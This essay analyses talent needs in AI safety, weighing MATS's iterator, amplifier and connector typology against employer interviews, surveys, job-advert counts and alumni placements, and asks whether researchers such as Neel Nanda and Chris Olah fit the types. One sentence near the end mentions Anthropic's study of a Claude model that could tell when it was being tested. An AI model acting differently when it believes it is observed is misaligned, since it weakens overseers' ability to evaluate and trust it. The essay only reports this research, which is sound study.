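The ranking for independent researchers has the weakest support. Funders said they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals in a few promising existing directions and fewer speculative new agendas. From this, yams and colleagues inferred that funders would prefer applicants to think like iterators. But the funders' preference was about topics, and a connector could satisfy it by using theory to find the decisive experiment in somebody else's research programme.

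Universities also wanted iterators most, but they valued connectors more than companies did. Frontier AI companies and most small safety organisations work mainly on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. University researchers take many other approaches to AI seriously too. University representatives therefore valued research that links transformers to older ideas about AI more than research that only solves problems specific to transformers. Making these links is close to a connector's work.

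Most organisations would still have made an exception for an experienced connector whose ideas had often proved important. When MATS asked one interviewee about hiring another "big ideas" person, they said the ideas would have to be really good, because many such people "don't actually have very good ideas". A good record might not be enough either. If an organisation's leaders don't believe in a connector's ideas, there is a limit to what even a famous one can do there.

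Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that another reason employers seldom advertise for connectors is that good connectors are already well known, and have either found a job or started their own organisation. An eight-person laboratory may depend completely on its founder's ideas yet never have a vacancy for a connector. Counting vacancies therefore understates how much of the field's work connectors do.

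### How hard each type is to find and train

yams and colleagues also judged the supply of each type. They asked how much the general job market values it, how easily the outside world can train people for it, and how far anyone neglects to train it in a form useful to AI safety. Then they looked at supply within AI safety itself. The interviews informed these judgements, but much of the reasoning is MATS's own.

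Employers thought amplifiers were the easiest to find outside the field. Business courses teach communication and management, ordinary jobs develop both, and much of the skill carries over between industries. Iterators are harder to recruit because they need deep technical knowledge. Universities, laboratories and coding bootcamps train many people with similar skills, but not always with the right balance of research judgement and coding speed, and a recruit from elsewhere may need six months or more of extra training. Connectors are nearly impossible to hire from outside, since the best way to learn to reason about AI safety is to spend a lot of time doing it.

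Training follows a similar order. The proposed way to train an iterator is to give a problem and a supportive community to someone with proven technical ability and an interest in AI safety. Amplifiers learn mostly in other jobs and then need time to get to know the field. Connectors need to argue with experts, who are busy and often work in places that outsiders can't easily enter. Connectors also produce little while they are learning, so a programme that trained many of them would spend a lot of money before anyone could tell whether the training had worked.

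Growing organisations couldn't find enough amplifiers, which is odd if amplifiers are so plentiful. The authors suggest this may be because non-technical staff in AI safety have to adapt to the field's habits in many small ways, and people who fit in easily may tend to be weaker in the social skills these organisations need.

The two definitions of "amplifier" suggest a simpler explanation. There are many good managers, but far fewer could also be useful researchers. Kidd compared hiring such a person to trying to hit two bullseyes. If one applicant in ten manages people very well, one in ten has enough research experience, and the two are unrelated, only one in a hundred meets both requirements. An organisation that requires only a little technical experience can choose from a much larger group.

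Iterators present a similar puzzle, since they are described as relatively straightforward to train but are reportedly in short supply. Training produces a beginner who can be useful fairly soon, but frontier AI companies wanted people who could run a series of experiments without much help, which takes longer to learn. A training programme could therefore turn out many iterators every year without filling those vacancies.

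There were too many beginner connectors and too few expert ones. Many MATS applicants were aspiring connectors, but few employers wanted to hire one. MATS concluded that, at least in the 2024 job market, the field might be attracting inexperienced connectors who weren't ready to refine their ideas or lead others.

It is also hard to tell which beginners will become good connectors. A few interviewees thought a general intelligence or programming test would be enough, but most trusted only long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. One suggested that MATS could find connectors by interviewing everyone who passed a first screening, and thought this would be cheaper and more accurate than tests. Some mentors already interviewed more than a tenth of their applicants. The authors thought iterators were easier to recognise from their past work. Amplifiers' backgrounds vary too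 much to describe in general, though management experience is a good sign.

MATS decided to favour iterators, to avoid selection rules that would exclude many amplifiers, and to treat the programme as a residency for connectors, without judging them heavily on short-term results. It favoured iterators partly because they are easy to identify, train and place. It also expected that experienced iterators could often do a connector's job. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd confirmed that MATS was placing people mainly as iterators. The choice makes sense for a short programme, but it partly reflects what MATS can produce rather than what employers want.

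### Fifty iterators, ten amplifiers and one or two connectors

The only figures for how many of each type employers wanted come from the comments under the 2024 report by yams and colleagues. A reader pointed out that each new person joining a crowded research direction probably adds less than the one before. A co-author replied that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and one or two connectors. The co-author thought each of these interviewees' agendas could probably employ more than a hundred iterators if managers and money were available.

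A request of this kind adds up to 61 or 62 people, of whom about 81% would be iterators, 16% amplifiers and 2 to 3% connectors. These percentages are only as reliable as the author's summary of many conversations. Few organisations of the time could have hired so many people, so the request is better read as a rough ratio than as a hiring plan. *Circuits Updates* (Olah, Carter and colleagues, 2024) estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time posts in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the exact computations inside a neural network, so hiring 50 more iterators would have doubled that field.

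Such a ratio doesn't show which type an employer should hire next. If a team has 15 researchers and three managers who can each supervise five, a sixteenth researcher would get little guidance and might repeat a colleague's work. A fourth manager would make room for five more researchers, so the team should hire a manager first, even though most of the people it needs are researchers.

Once the manager arrives, the next five hires should all be researchers, and then the team needs another manager. Five in every six hires are therefore researchers. If MATS had interviewed the team leader just before the fourth manager arrived, the leader would have answered "amplifiers", and a month later "iterators", even if the team's plans had stayed the same. In reality, managers don't abruptly become ineffective when they take on a sixth person, so the need for another manager builds gradually.

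The request for 50 iterators and 10 amplifiers also works out to five researchers per manager, the low end of the same author's estimate of five to ten. At ten per manager, 50 iterators would need only five amplifiers, and about 91% of the hires in each cycle would be researchers.

The author credited managers with about half of their team's output, and so valued each at between 2.5 and 5 employees. That value depends on the organisation's circumstances. If an organisation can't recruit any iterators, another manager may have nobody to manage. If it already has a researcher who would manage well, it can promote that person and recruit another iterator. The author therefore thought the field needed somewhat fewer new amplifiers than the ratio implied.

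Promotion is harder in teams that grow quickly. The same author says organisations usually promote people who have been there for at least a year. Kidd said in January 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year. If a team of 20 researchers triples to 60 and each manager supervises ten, it needs six managers instead of two. Only 20 of the 60 would have been there for a year, so promoting four of them would take a fifth of the experienced researchers away from full-time research.

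Employers asked for few connectors, but a field may need very few and still depend on them heavily if one good agenda can occupy 50 people. The better evidence against hiring more connectors is that people who ran laboratories told Kidd they had more ideas than they could pursue and needed people to carry them out. If those ideas ran out or proved worthless, one more connector could be more useful than ten more iterators, although connectors would still make up only a small fraction of the staff.

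### Anthropic's search for managers

The member of Anthropic's interpretability team who had defended research engineers in the comments also disputed the ranking for frontier AI companies. In April 2024, a month before MATS published its report, the team had announced that its most important vacancy was for managers, and it expected a lack of them to limit its growth. The role had been hard to fill because the team wanted somebody who had worked in research or engineering, enjoyed managing people and projects, and was enthusiastic about the team's research.

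A MATS author replied that this didn't contradict the report, because the report described many organisations while the objection concerned one, and because the number of managers a company needs doesn't show how much each one matters. Olah and colleagues wrote that the team had 17 people, had hired ten in 2023 and expected to keep growing into 2025. By the MATS author's ratio, another ten researchers would have needed one or two more managers. Managers would then have been between 9% and 17% of the new staff, but could still have been the most urgent hires.

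Even so, the published ranking was wrong for the interpretability team. In their table, yams and colleagues had defined the symbol to mean "are prioritized over", which is a claim about importance, and the team gave priority to managers. The reply defended a different claim, that companies need a larger number of iterators. The ranking may still have been right for most teams at frontier AI companies.

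The exception makes more sense if team size matters more than company size. The interpretability team had 17 people, about as many as the growing organisations that wanted amplifiers most, and its members had the same need to coordinate their work. MATS grouped all safety teams at frontier AI companies together, so its ranking could easily have hidden differences between a team of five and a team of 20.

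The MATS author also predicted that if a lack of managers seriously held Anthropic back, the company would make the job less demanding, as DeepMind had. Anthropic had already begun to do this. Its April 2024 job advert, *Team Manager, Interpretability*, explained that its three interpretability subteams needed engineering, research, project management and people management. Anthropic thought leading all of this was too much for one person in a larger team, so it preferred to pair a manager with a technical lead.

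The manager would run recruitment, look after people's careers and improve the way the team worked, but wouldn't have the main responsibility for its research direction. Anthropic wanted at least two years of management experience, and listed a year of research or engineering only as something strong candidates might also have. The job fits the looser of the 2024 definitions of an amplifier. The salary of $320,000 to $485,000 suggests that Anthropic considered it very valuable. Dividing the work between two people evidently hadn't made it easy to find a manager.

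By January 2026, Anthropic said in its advert *Research Manager, Interpretability* that it no longer had open management posts on the team and was only inviting people to express an interest. It was still actively hiring research engineers and research scientists. This fits the hiring cycle if the team had found its managers, but Anthropic gave no reason, and it may have promoted researchers or changed its plans.

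The later advert also asked for more, contrary to the MATS author's prediction. It sought candidates who had managed highly technical teams for at least two to five years and had a background in machine learning or a related field. They would also have to maintain a deep understanding of the team's technical work. Perhaps the team had learned that its managers needed this knowledge. It was also free to be more selective because it had no post to fill.

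Companies can postpone hiring managers by giving each existing manager more people. Kidd had heard of people at OpenAI who managed 10 to 20 staff, and of one person on Anthropic's alignment science team who managed 18. At 18 researchers per manager, only about 5% of hires have to be managers. But spending an hour a week with each of 18 people takes up nearly half of a manager's 40-hour week.

Kidd said that organisations like these ask whether an applicant is good enough to justify the extra management, and whether that person could soon help with managing. They may therefore advertise for a researcher while hoping to find a future manager. Some of the demand for amplifiers thus appears as vacancies for iterators, and counting or ranking the three types can't show how much.

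In February 2026, Kidd told Into AI Safety that organisations with 10 to 30 FTE still wanted amplifiers most, and that larger companies wanted them almost as much as iterators. This is a smaller gap in demand between the two types than a reader might infer from the 2024 ranking. Demand may have changed since then, or Kidd may have been describing more precisely what MATS had originally heard.

### The interviews of late 2025

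John Teichman conducted the 23 later interviews for MATS, analysed them and wrote the report, with guidance from Kidd and reviews from colleagues. The interviewees came from AI companies, nonprofits, safety businesses, funders, think tanks and government bodies. Most led teams or programmes, had founded organisations or hired staff. MATS chose the organisations using its own knowledge of the field. It described the result as a synthesis of impressions and warned that it had fewer interviews about governance than about technical work.

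The two rounds of interviews can't be used to measure how much demand changed. MATS gave no counts in either year and didn't say how many people took part in both, so a difference could mean that employers had changed their minds or that MATS had spoken to different employers. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, the later report's author replied that MATS hadn't formally checked but had the impression that the three types were still sound.

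Teichman was working for an organisation that had been using the three types for more than a year, so the later interviews aren't an independent test of whether employers divide people in this way. In both rounds, MATS also relied on what employers said they wanted, which may differ from whom they hire. An employer who wants an amplifier may hire another iterator if no amplifiers apply. MATS didn't compare employers' answers with the people they went on to hire, or interview the applicants they rejected.

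Technical employers still strongly preferred iterators, though most expected connectors to become more valuable as AI systems took over routine experiments. Demand was growing for amplifiers who could support researchers, manage projects across several organisations, and help others act on technical findings, especially in government. The author added in a comment that many governance jobs roughly fit the amplifier type but require more than the name suggests. Someone who helps a government act on a technical proposal needs to understand the technology, know how the institution works, and explain both to non-technical people.

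The most common obstacle for technical organisations was a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors. Even with enough money, an organisation can take on only as many beginners as its senior researchers can mentor well. Employers therefore looked for people who needed very little supervision, typically senior researchers who could set an agenda from the start. Some large organisations had people with time to supervise new staff, but internal headcount rules prevented them from hiring.

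The preference for people who can set agendas is hard to reconcile with the preference for iterators, whom MATS defined in the same report as people who work quickly on established agendas. This may be because employers cared about experience at least as much as type. In 2024, frontier AI companies had wanted experienced iterators, and most organisations would have considered a connector with a strong record. Employers may want somebody with six years of good research as either type, while a beginner may struggle to find work even as the type employers say they want most.

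An amplifier can only partly relieve the shortage of supervisors. Suppose a senior researcher spends two hours a week on each junior, one on results and one on planning, deadlines and career advice. An amplifier who takes over the second hour lets the researcher supervise twice as many people in the same time. But somebody still has to notice when an impressive result comes from a flaw in the data, and an amplifier with little research experience may not be able to. The field needs both more managers and more experienced researchers who are willing to teach.

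The shortage also perpetuates itself, because an organisation that hires only people who need no supervision doesn't train anyone to become a supervisor. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, between 2,000 and 2,500 people were likely to finish research fellowships in 2026. If organisations hired half of them and each supervisor could take five to ten, they would need between 100 and 250 supervisors for these recruits alone.

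Because a bad hire takes up so much of a supervisor's time, employers gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had, than to qualifications, interviews or publications. Ordinary academic references were of little use because, as one employer put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Employers wanted mentors to assess fellows in a standard format covering qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence.

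Employers disagreed about how long they needed to observe a candidate. Some thought a three-month fellowship was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them see four or five times as many people. A short trial may be enough for an employer who wants an iterator to join a well-run team, but it is less likely to show whether someone can choose a good problem and abandon a bad one.

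Employers also found gaps in candidates' technical skills. They wanted people who could navigate a large codebase, coordinate changes with several teams, and judge whether to write quick code for a single experiment or code that others would use for years. Some suggested that fellowships give participants a large shared codebase to work on, so they could practise these skills before applying for jobs.

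These skills matter most at frontier AI companies, where MATS found that safety work had two tracks. People on the research track explore and test new ideas, and people on the implementation track put those ideas into products that have to do many other things well. For example, a researcher might find a training method that halves the number of harmful answers. An implementation engineer would then have to get it working without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right.

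Companies usually fill implementation jobs with their own engineers, who know the systems and standards. The work requires years of software experience, and nobody can study it properly from outside the company. Fellows from programmes like MATS therefore have a better chance on the research track, especially if they are strongly committed to safety or have a particular skill, such as evaluating language models.

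The three types suit the research track much better. An implementation engineer, much like Ifeoma, the infrastructure engineer, may spend months making a known method work reliably without testing a new idea about safety or managing anybody. Companies mostly fill these jobs internally, so a frontier AI company could double the number of people working to make its products safe without creating a vacancy for an iterator from outside.

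## What surveys, job adverts and placements show

Other evidence supports the MATS interviews' finding that AI safety organisations struggle to hire managers. It also suggests that the people in shortest supply are often chiefs of staff, programme managers and founders, many of whom need less technical knowledge than an amplifier. Nearly half of the job adverts that 80,000 Hours lists from frontier AI companies call for information security skills, which none of the three types covers.

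### What leaders couldn't find

For *Survey results* (2025), 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who ran organisations trying to make AGI (artificial general intelligence) go well for humanity. It asked what sort of people they would hire in the coming years, how newcomers could learn the necessary skills, and which qualities were hardest to find. It didn't publish a breakdown of the roles they expected to fill, so we can't use the survey to check MATS's ranking of the three types.

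These leaders had trouble finding great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Only the chief of staff resembles one of the three types. A chief of staff takes work off a senior leader, and 80,000 Hours thought the role's main skill was building organisations, which is close to what an amplifier does. But a chief of staff at a policy institute may never need to read a machine learning paper. A researcher of any type might fit the other three descriptions.

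This list doesn't show that iterators are easy to hire. Some respondents hired for policy work, and a think tank that can't find Mandarin speakers has no reason to mention machine learning researchers.

Several of the leaders thought that talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, could learn enough about AI safety from a short course or fellowship to get hired, though they excluded technical research from this advice. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* set a higher standard for senior posts. A top candidate might have led operations while an organisation grew from a handful of people to 30 or more, or from 30 to more than 100. These views are compatible if the shortage is mostly of senior people.

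That guide cites two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, in which organisations struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts, including chief operating officer, chief of staff, director of operations, and senior manager of programmes or people. One of the two may be the 2025 survey, so the guide may add less new evidence than it seems to. An expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers were much harder to find than researchers because fewer candidates wanted the job.

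Some of the other support comes from MATS itself. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* lists research managers, executives and founders among the people the field lacks. The list came from a conversation with Kidd, though 80,000 Hours added that other leaders were telling it similar things.

For *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot Impact also interviewed more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. Their main difficulty was finding people who cared deeply about AI risk and could lead work independently. Employers likewise told MATS in late 2025 that they needed people who could manage without much supervision. This need concerns experience more than type, since an iterator, a connector or an amplifier could meet it.

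*Survey of AI safety leaders* (2026), which had a different purpose, provides weaker evidence. It reports the answers of 59 people who attended a small summit on existential risk in February 2026. Attendees broadly agreed that a lack of talent, not money, was holding AI safety back. When 58 of them chose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources, 15% picked technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. Advocacy and policy ranked near the top.

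Someone could give that answer because they think technical research has enough people, or because they think it has enough money but poor management. The results also depend on who was invited. One critic estimated that the invitees represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and complained that the organisers had given attendees memos arguing for some of the priorities the attendees later endorsed. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos.

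### The case for generalists

In April 2026, Constellation, a shared office, and Kairos, which supports AI safety groups at universities, argued that the lack of competent generalists was one of the largest gaps in AI safety. By generalists they meant people such as programme managers, recruiters, grantmakers, field-builders, chiefs of staff and founders. They based this on two years of running training programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months.

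The organisers counted more than 20 research fellowships and roughly seven fellowships for other work. Those seven would train about 300 people in 2026, while 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows were expected that year, or about seven or eight for every fellow on another path. The organisers also estimated that a few thousand people worked as researchers and a few hundred did the other jobs, so the fellowships were training people in roughly the proportions in which the field already employed them. Evidence of a shortage would have to show that those proportions are wrong.

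The number of suitable applicants is better evidence. Constellation and Kairos reported that research vacancies often attracted dozens of qualified people, while other vacancies attracted hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five met the main requirements. These were commitment to the mission, good knowledge of AI safety, and general competence. The two organisations based their figures on experience and on what other organisations had told them, not on a systematic count. They were also announcing a programme to train generalists, so they had an interest in reporting a shortage.

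They claimed that generalists were harder to find than researchers, and that the shortage stopped organisations from turning money and ideas into work. They did not claim that a generalist does more good than a researcher.

Their programme, the Generator Residency, planned to take 15 to 30 people from 15 June to 28 August 2026. It offered $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. Residents would spend the first few weeks meeting people and refining a proposal, then carry it out with a project budget. The organisers suggested that residents run a conference, set up a recruitment system for several small organisations, or distribute computing power to independent researchers.

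This is a sensible way to teach management, because residents have to get something done through other people and future employers can see how it went. But many of the suggested projects need little technical skill, so the residency trains a broader group than amplifiers. The organisers hoped that most residents who wanted jobs would have one within a year of finishing, so they can't fully judge the results before August 2027.

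The residency followed the Astra Fellowship's field-building track, which had only two fellows in the first half of 2026. One was Weronika Zurek, whose *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) is the largest count of what employers advertise for.

Funders describe a similar shortage of founders. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) says that no significant project is working on most of the activities it would like to see. It attributes this mainly to a lack of promising applications. Examples of these activities include advocacy in countries that the field has neglected and software to protect AI developers from theft.

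Founders may also find it harder than researchers to earn a funder's trust. Kidd told Haimes that a researcher can publish an excellent paper and get a reference from a leading scientist, but someone who wants to start an organisation has no equally clear way to show promise. Kidd thought references from top researchers were one reason MATS alumni had succeeded as founders. A capable organiser who has never worked with those researchers may therefore look weaker to funders than a researcher who has never run anything.

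### Two per cent of applicants

MATS's own hiring rate of 2 to 3% for operations jobs seems to contradict all this. Kidd explained in a written comment that there were "just a ton of applicants". If so many people want these jobs, it is hard to see how organisations could be short of candidates.

A hiring rate of 2% means that 50 people applied for each post. It doesn't show how many of them could have done the job. If two employers each hired one person from 50 applicants, both would have a hiring rate of 2%, even if one had 50 excellent applicants and the other had only one excellent applicant.

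Applications also overstate the number of people available, because the same person can apply to many employers. If 20 organisations each want a programme manager and the same five strong candidates apply to all of them, each organisation receives five strong applications, but only five organisations can hire one of these candidates. The other 15 must hire somebody weaker or leave the post empty. An employer with a good reputation may always get its first choice and never notice a shortage.

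MATS was probably also recruiting for different work. Kidd wrote that many jobs in personnel, finance, law, marketing and facilities don't require specialist knowledge of AI safety or a deep commitment to the mission. Constellation and Kairos agreed that organisations can fill such posts from outside the field. Their complaint was about programme management and similar work, which requires judging which projects are worth doing. Neither kind of job is quite the same as an amplifier's, which also requires technical understanding.

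Employers could still be creating some of the shortage themselves if they reject experienced managers who could quickly learn the field. Some hiring managers believe that a competent senior professional can learn enough about AI safety in weeks. 80,000 Hours is less optimistic, because much of the relevant knowledge is unwritten and busy staff are reluctant to teach it.

One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 candidates in a round who immediately looked qualified. Another organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background did very well. CVs can therefore make the supply of good managers look larger than it is, but they can also hide people worth hiring. Employers would learn more by giving some experienced outsiders a trial than by counting applications.

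### Three years of job adverts

80,000 Hours attaches one or more skill labels to each advert on its job board. Zurek counted the labels on 3,654 adverts for AI safety and security jobs at 540 organisations, from 13 March 2023 to 9 March 2026. The frontier AI companies in the count were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek.

| Employer | Adverts | Research | Research and software engineering | Most common other skill |
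|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | 645 | 239 (37%) | 111 (17%) | Information security, 314 (49%) |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 205 (47%) | 43 (10%) | Policy, 131 (30%) |
| Public institutions | 386 | 186 (48%) | 60 (16%) | Policy, 212 (55%) |
| Universities | 229 | 196 (86%) | 23 (10%) | Policy, 51 (22%) |
| All adverts | 3,654 | 1,571 (43%) | 362 (10%) | Policy, 890 (24%) |

An advert can appear in several columns. More than half came from employers that Zurek didn't put in any of the four groups, many of them small companies.

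The labels don't match the three types exactly. The 362 adverts that combined research with software engineering are the closest match for iterators, and the 148 that combined research with management are the closest match for amplifiers, a ratio of about 2.4 to one. Some people MATS interviewed in 2024 wanted about five iterators for every amplifier, so demand for amplifiers seems relatively greater in the adverts.

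That comparison is very rough. "Research" includes policy research, and 414 adverts carried both labels. The job board also records only the most important skills, so an advert for a manager who must understand experiments may have no research label, and many iterator jobs may have no engineering label. These figures can't show demand for connectors, because an employer who wants a new research agenda and one who wants someone to extend an old one would both advertise for research.

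The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, placed 215 of the adverts. Of these, 24 (11%) combined research with management, compared with 4% of all adverts. This suggests that the institute particularly wanted people who could manage research, though the roles may not all have been technical.

Zurek also looked at 349 adverts for leaders, with titles such as director, head or chief. About 52% had the management label and 36% had operations, but only 9% had research and 3% software engineering. Zurek concluded that turning researchers into leaders was probably not the way to fill these posts. These figures support the case for generalists more than the case for amplifiers. But some of the jobs may require technical knowledge that the labels don't cover, as Zurek acknowledged, and connectors who founded the organisations they lead didn't get their jobs through adverts.

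Information security is the largest gap in the MATS typology when it is applied to frontier AI companies. People in these jobs may protect a model from thieves or keep intruders out of a company's network, without doing research or managing anyone. Of the 314 security adverts, 129 also asked for software engineering. The share of security adverts partly depends on 80,000 Hours, which lists jobs it thinks could do a lot of good. If it considers security at AI companies especially valuable, its board will contain a larger share of security jobs than a random sample of safety work would.

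Two adverts for a chief of staff show that the same job title can cover different work. In *Chief of Staff*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) sought someone to run its president's schedule of meetings and decisions, and to get projects finished across six areas of work. It asked for 5 to 12 years' experience as a chief of staff, in programme management or in similar senior jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Expression of Interest* uses the title for someone who would help to run its operations team. Judging by their main duties, the CAIS job is close to an amplifier's, while the 80,000 Hours job is operations.

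In 2026, Coefficient Giving advertised for grantmakers to design new funding programmes, research where money should go, and maintain relationships across the field. This job combines an analyst's work with an amplifier's. The organisation also sought two chiefs of staff and a programme officer, and considered these jobs at least as valuable as grantmaking. Its advert for a *Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)* offers $319,000 to $416,000 for research on where to spend money to reduce catastrophic risks. Despite the title, the successful applicant might never run an experiment on an AI system, and would be neither a connector nor an iterator.

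### Where MATS alumni went

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in early to mid-2024. Of the 72 who replied, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one person in the published figures was working on making AI more capable, though two more alumni who reported such work replied too late to be included.

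The two main groups together make up 78% of respondents, but only 46% of alumni replied. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the about 85 people who didn't reply worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. People who had left the field may have been less inclined to answer, but so may people with demanding new jobs, so it isn't clear whether the survey overstates or understates the share.

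Employers may have hired fewer than 78% of respondents, because that figure includes independent researchers, who may have had grants and no employer. MATS also counted internships together with jobs. About 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details of what happened next, 64% had accepted an offer.

The survey can't show how many alumni became amplifiers, because MATS asked about the subject of their work, not their duties. A research manager and a researcher on the same project could give the same answer. One in five respondents described another achievement, such as organising conferences or starting a research organisation, but these are not necessarily amplifier roles.

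MATS later reported that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni worked on AI safety and that 10% had founded an organisation in the field. Public profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships show that 11% had gone on to another fellowship, although the figure was 7% for MATS. The profiles included people still in their first fellowship, some of whom may have started another later.

By January 2026 MATS had about 446 alumni, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Kidd told Haimes the next month that relatively few had taken jobs as amplifiers, but gave no number. One of Kidd's examples was Claire Short, who became a research manager at MATS and founded Athena, a mentorship programme for women. Another was an alumnus who helped found Catalyze Impact, which supports new AI safety organisations. Kidd is also a MATS alumnus who became an amplifier.

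MATS placed people mostly as iterators, but it had selected them mainly for their ability to do research and given them research mentors, so its placements don't show that employers had little use for amplifiers. Amplifiers may have entered the field by another route, and Kidd described MATS as a stepping stone for some amplifiers rather than a programme that trained them.

### Why needs, adverts and hires differ

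Interviews, adverts and placements can give conflicting results even when all are accurate. Suppose an organisation needs six iterators and three programme managers. It already knows two good iterators and hires them without advertising. It advertises the other seven posts, fills the four iterator posts within a month, finds only one manager, and advertises the last two posts again.

In an interview, the organisation's director would have asked for twice as many iterators as managers. The job board would show four adverts for iterators and five for managers, while the placement records would show six iterators and one manager. The organisation would seem to want hardly any managers judging by placements alone, but more managers than iterators judging by adverts alone.

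Counting the vacancies open on a single day also overstates the share of hiring that goes to roles that are slow to fill. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 open posts at eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026. About 46% had explicitly senior titles, including chief of staff and director, and only 6% were open to people early in their careers. These figures fit employers' complaints about a lack of senior staff, but slower hiring for senior posts would produce the same pattern. If an organisation hires 12 junior and 12 senior people a year, and junior posts take one month to fill while senior posts take six, it will on average have one junior and six senior vacancies open. Six-sevenths of its open vacancies will be for senior people, although they make up only half its hires.

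Zurek largely avoided this problem by counting three years of adverts, but some employers may have posted the same job more than once or hired several people from one advert. Adverts also miss private searches, which Zurek thought were especially common for senior posts. AIS Hiring Snapshot warns that public vacancies don't measure what the field needs.

Evidence on planned and completed hires is much rarer. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that the organisation routinely hires fewer people in a round than it planned. When a strong candidate turns down an offer, it often hires nobody rather than take a slightly weaker candidate. The money that an additional grantmaker could have given away then usually goes unspent for another year.

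Some organisations respond by asking a researcher to manage the team, even if that person would rather do research. The vacancy then disappears from the job board, but the organisation still has too few people suited to management and has also lost some of a researcher's time.

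## Do well-known researchers fit the types?

Neel Nanda became a manager in much this way, though he turned out to enjoy it. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had joined Google DeepMind expecting to do his own research, but the head of its mechanistic interpretability team stepped down a few months later and Nanda took over. yams and colleagues name him as an iterator, alongside Ethan Perez, Chris Olah and Dan Hendrycks. They name Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner as connectors. They name no individual amplifier, though they say amplifiers staff most field-building organisations, including MATS.

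The authors justify only one of their eight choices in any detail. Perez, who worked at Anthropic when they wrote, is their central example of an iterator because he sets priorities well and makes good use of waiting time during projects. For the others, readers have to compare the definitions with the careers. They can ask who posed the questions a researcher worked on, who ran the experiments, and whom the researcher managed, then ask again some years later. The types may describe lasting traits if the answers hardly change, but they look more like career stages if the answers change in the same order for everyone. If the answers change from one project to the next, the types are probably better thought of as tasks.

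### From running experiments to choosing them

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2023) is an early paper of Nanda's about grokking. In grokking, a small neural network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then much later suddenly gets the new ones right too. The paper studied networks that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 makes 7.

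Nanda worked out how one of these networks did it. The network turned each number into an angle and added the angles with trigonometry. It then picked an answer by adding up five waves that all peak at the correct one. A single wave wouldn't be enough, because one of them reaches 1 at the correct answer and 0.998 at an answer that is wrong by eight. A second wave falls to −0.990 at that wrong answer, so the two add up to 0.008 there and 2 at the correct answer.

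Once Nanda knew which five frequencies mattered, he could follow the new method as it formed. He measured how well the network did with only those frequencies and how much worse it did without them. The method formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, well before the sudden improvement.

The paper is unusually clear about who did what. Other researchers had discovered grokking. Tom Lieberum built a minimal version of the addition network and noticed repeating patterns inside it, and Jacob Steinhardt suggested looking for measures of progress. Nanda did the reverse engineering and found the main evidence. Lawrence Chan and Jess Smith checked whether the results held for other networks, and Chan and Steinhardt did much to make the paper clear. Nanda fits the definition of an iterator well, because he had no team of his own and used fast, careful experiments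 to work on a puzzle that others had found.

His results also gave other people something to build on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, treats grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely. Later researchers explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. From this they predicted two new effects, including one in which a network goes back to memorising, and then found both.

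By 2025, at age 26, Nanda led the DeepMind team and had mentored about 50 people, seven of whom were doing important work at frontier AI companies. ML Anthology lists 46 publications under his name. On several from 2026 he is listed last, where AI papers usually put the supervisor. Steinhardt was listed last on the grokking paper. yams and colleagues suggest that if two postdocs have spent equally long in academia, the one with more papers of the same quality is the better iterator. Applied to Nanda now, that test would partly count the work of people he supervises.

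Nanda has also changed what his team works on. According to his MATS mentor profile (*Neel Nanda*), he has been growing more pessimistic since mid-2024 about ambitious attempts to understand networks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he explained that his team would now test its methods on practical tasks linked to safety. He drew on Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could tell when it was being tested, where pushing the model's internal activity in one direction had worked better than more complex methods.

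This is a connector's job by the looser definition in MATS's follow-up study. But Nanda based the change on experimental results, as yams and colleagues expect an experienced iterator to do.

Nanda attributes most of his success to luck. Interpretability was tiny when he entered it, and he points out that people in a fast-growing field can soon be among the most experienced whether or not they are especially good. The faster a field grows, the more senior four years of experience makes someone. If nobody leaves, only one person in 16 has been there that long in a field that doubles every year, compared with about two in five at the 1.25-fold annual growth that Kidd estimated for AI safety as a whole.

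### Two founders of research agendas

Olah is harder to place. He started OpenAI's interpretability team after leaving Google Brain. *Mechanistic?* (2024), a history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", quotes his reasons for using it. Shortly before he left Google, a senior colleague told him that all interpretability was worthless. The colleague disliked saliency maps, pictures that mark which parts of an input most affected a network's answer. Olah wanted such sceptics to look again, so he chose the word "mechanistic" to signal a different goal, understanding how a network's weights (the numbers it learns in training) map to algorithms.

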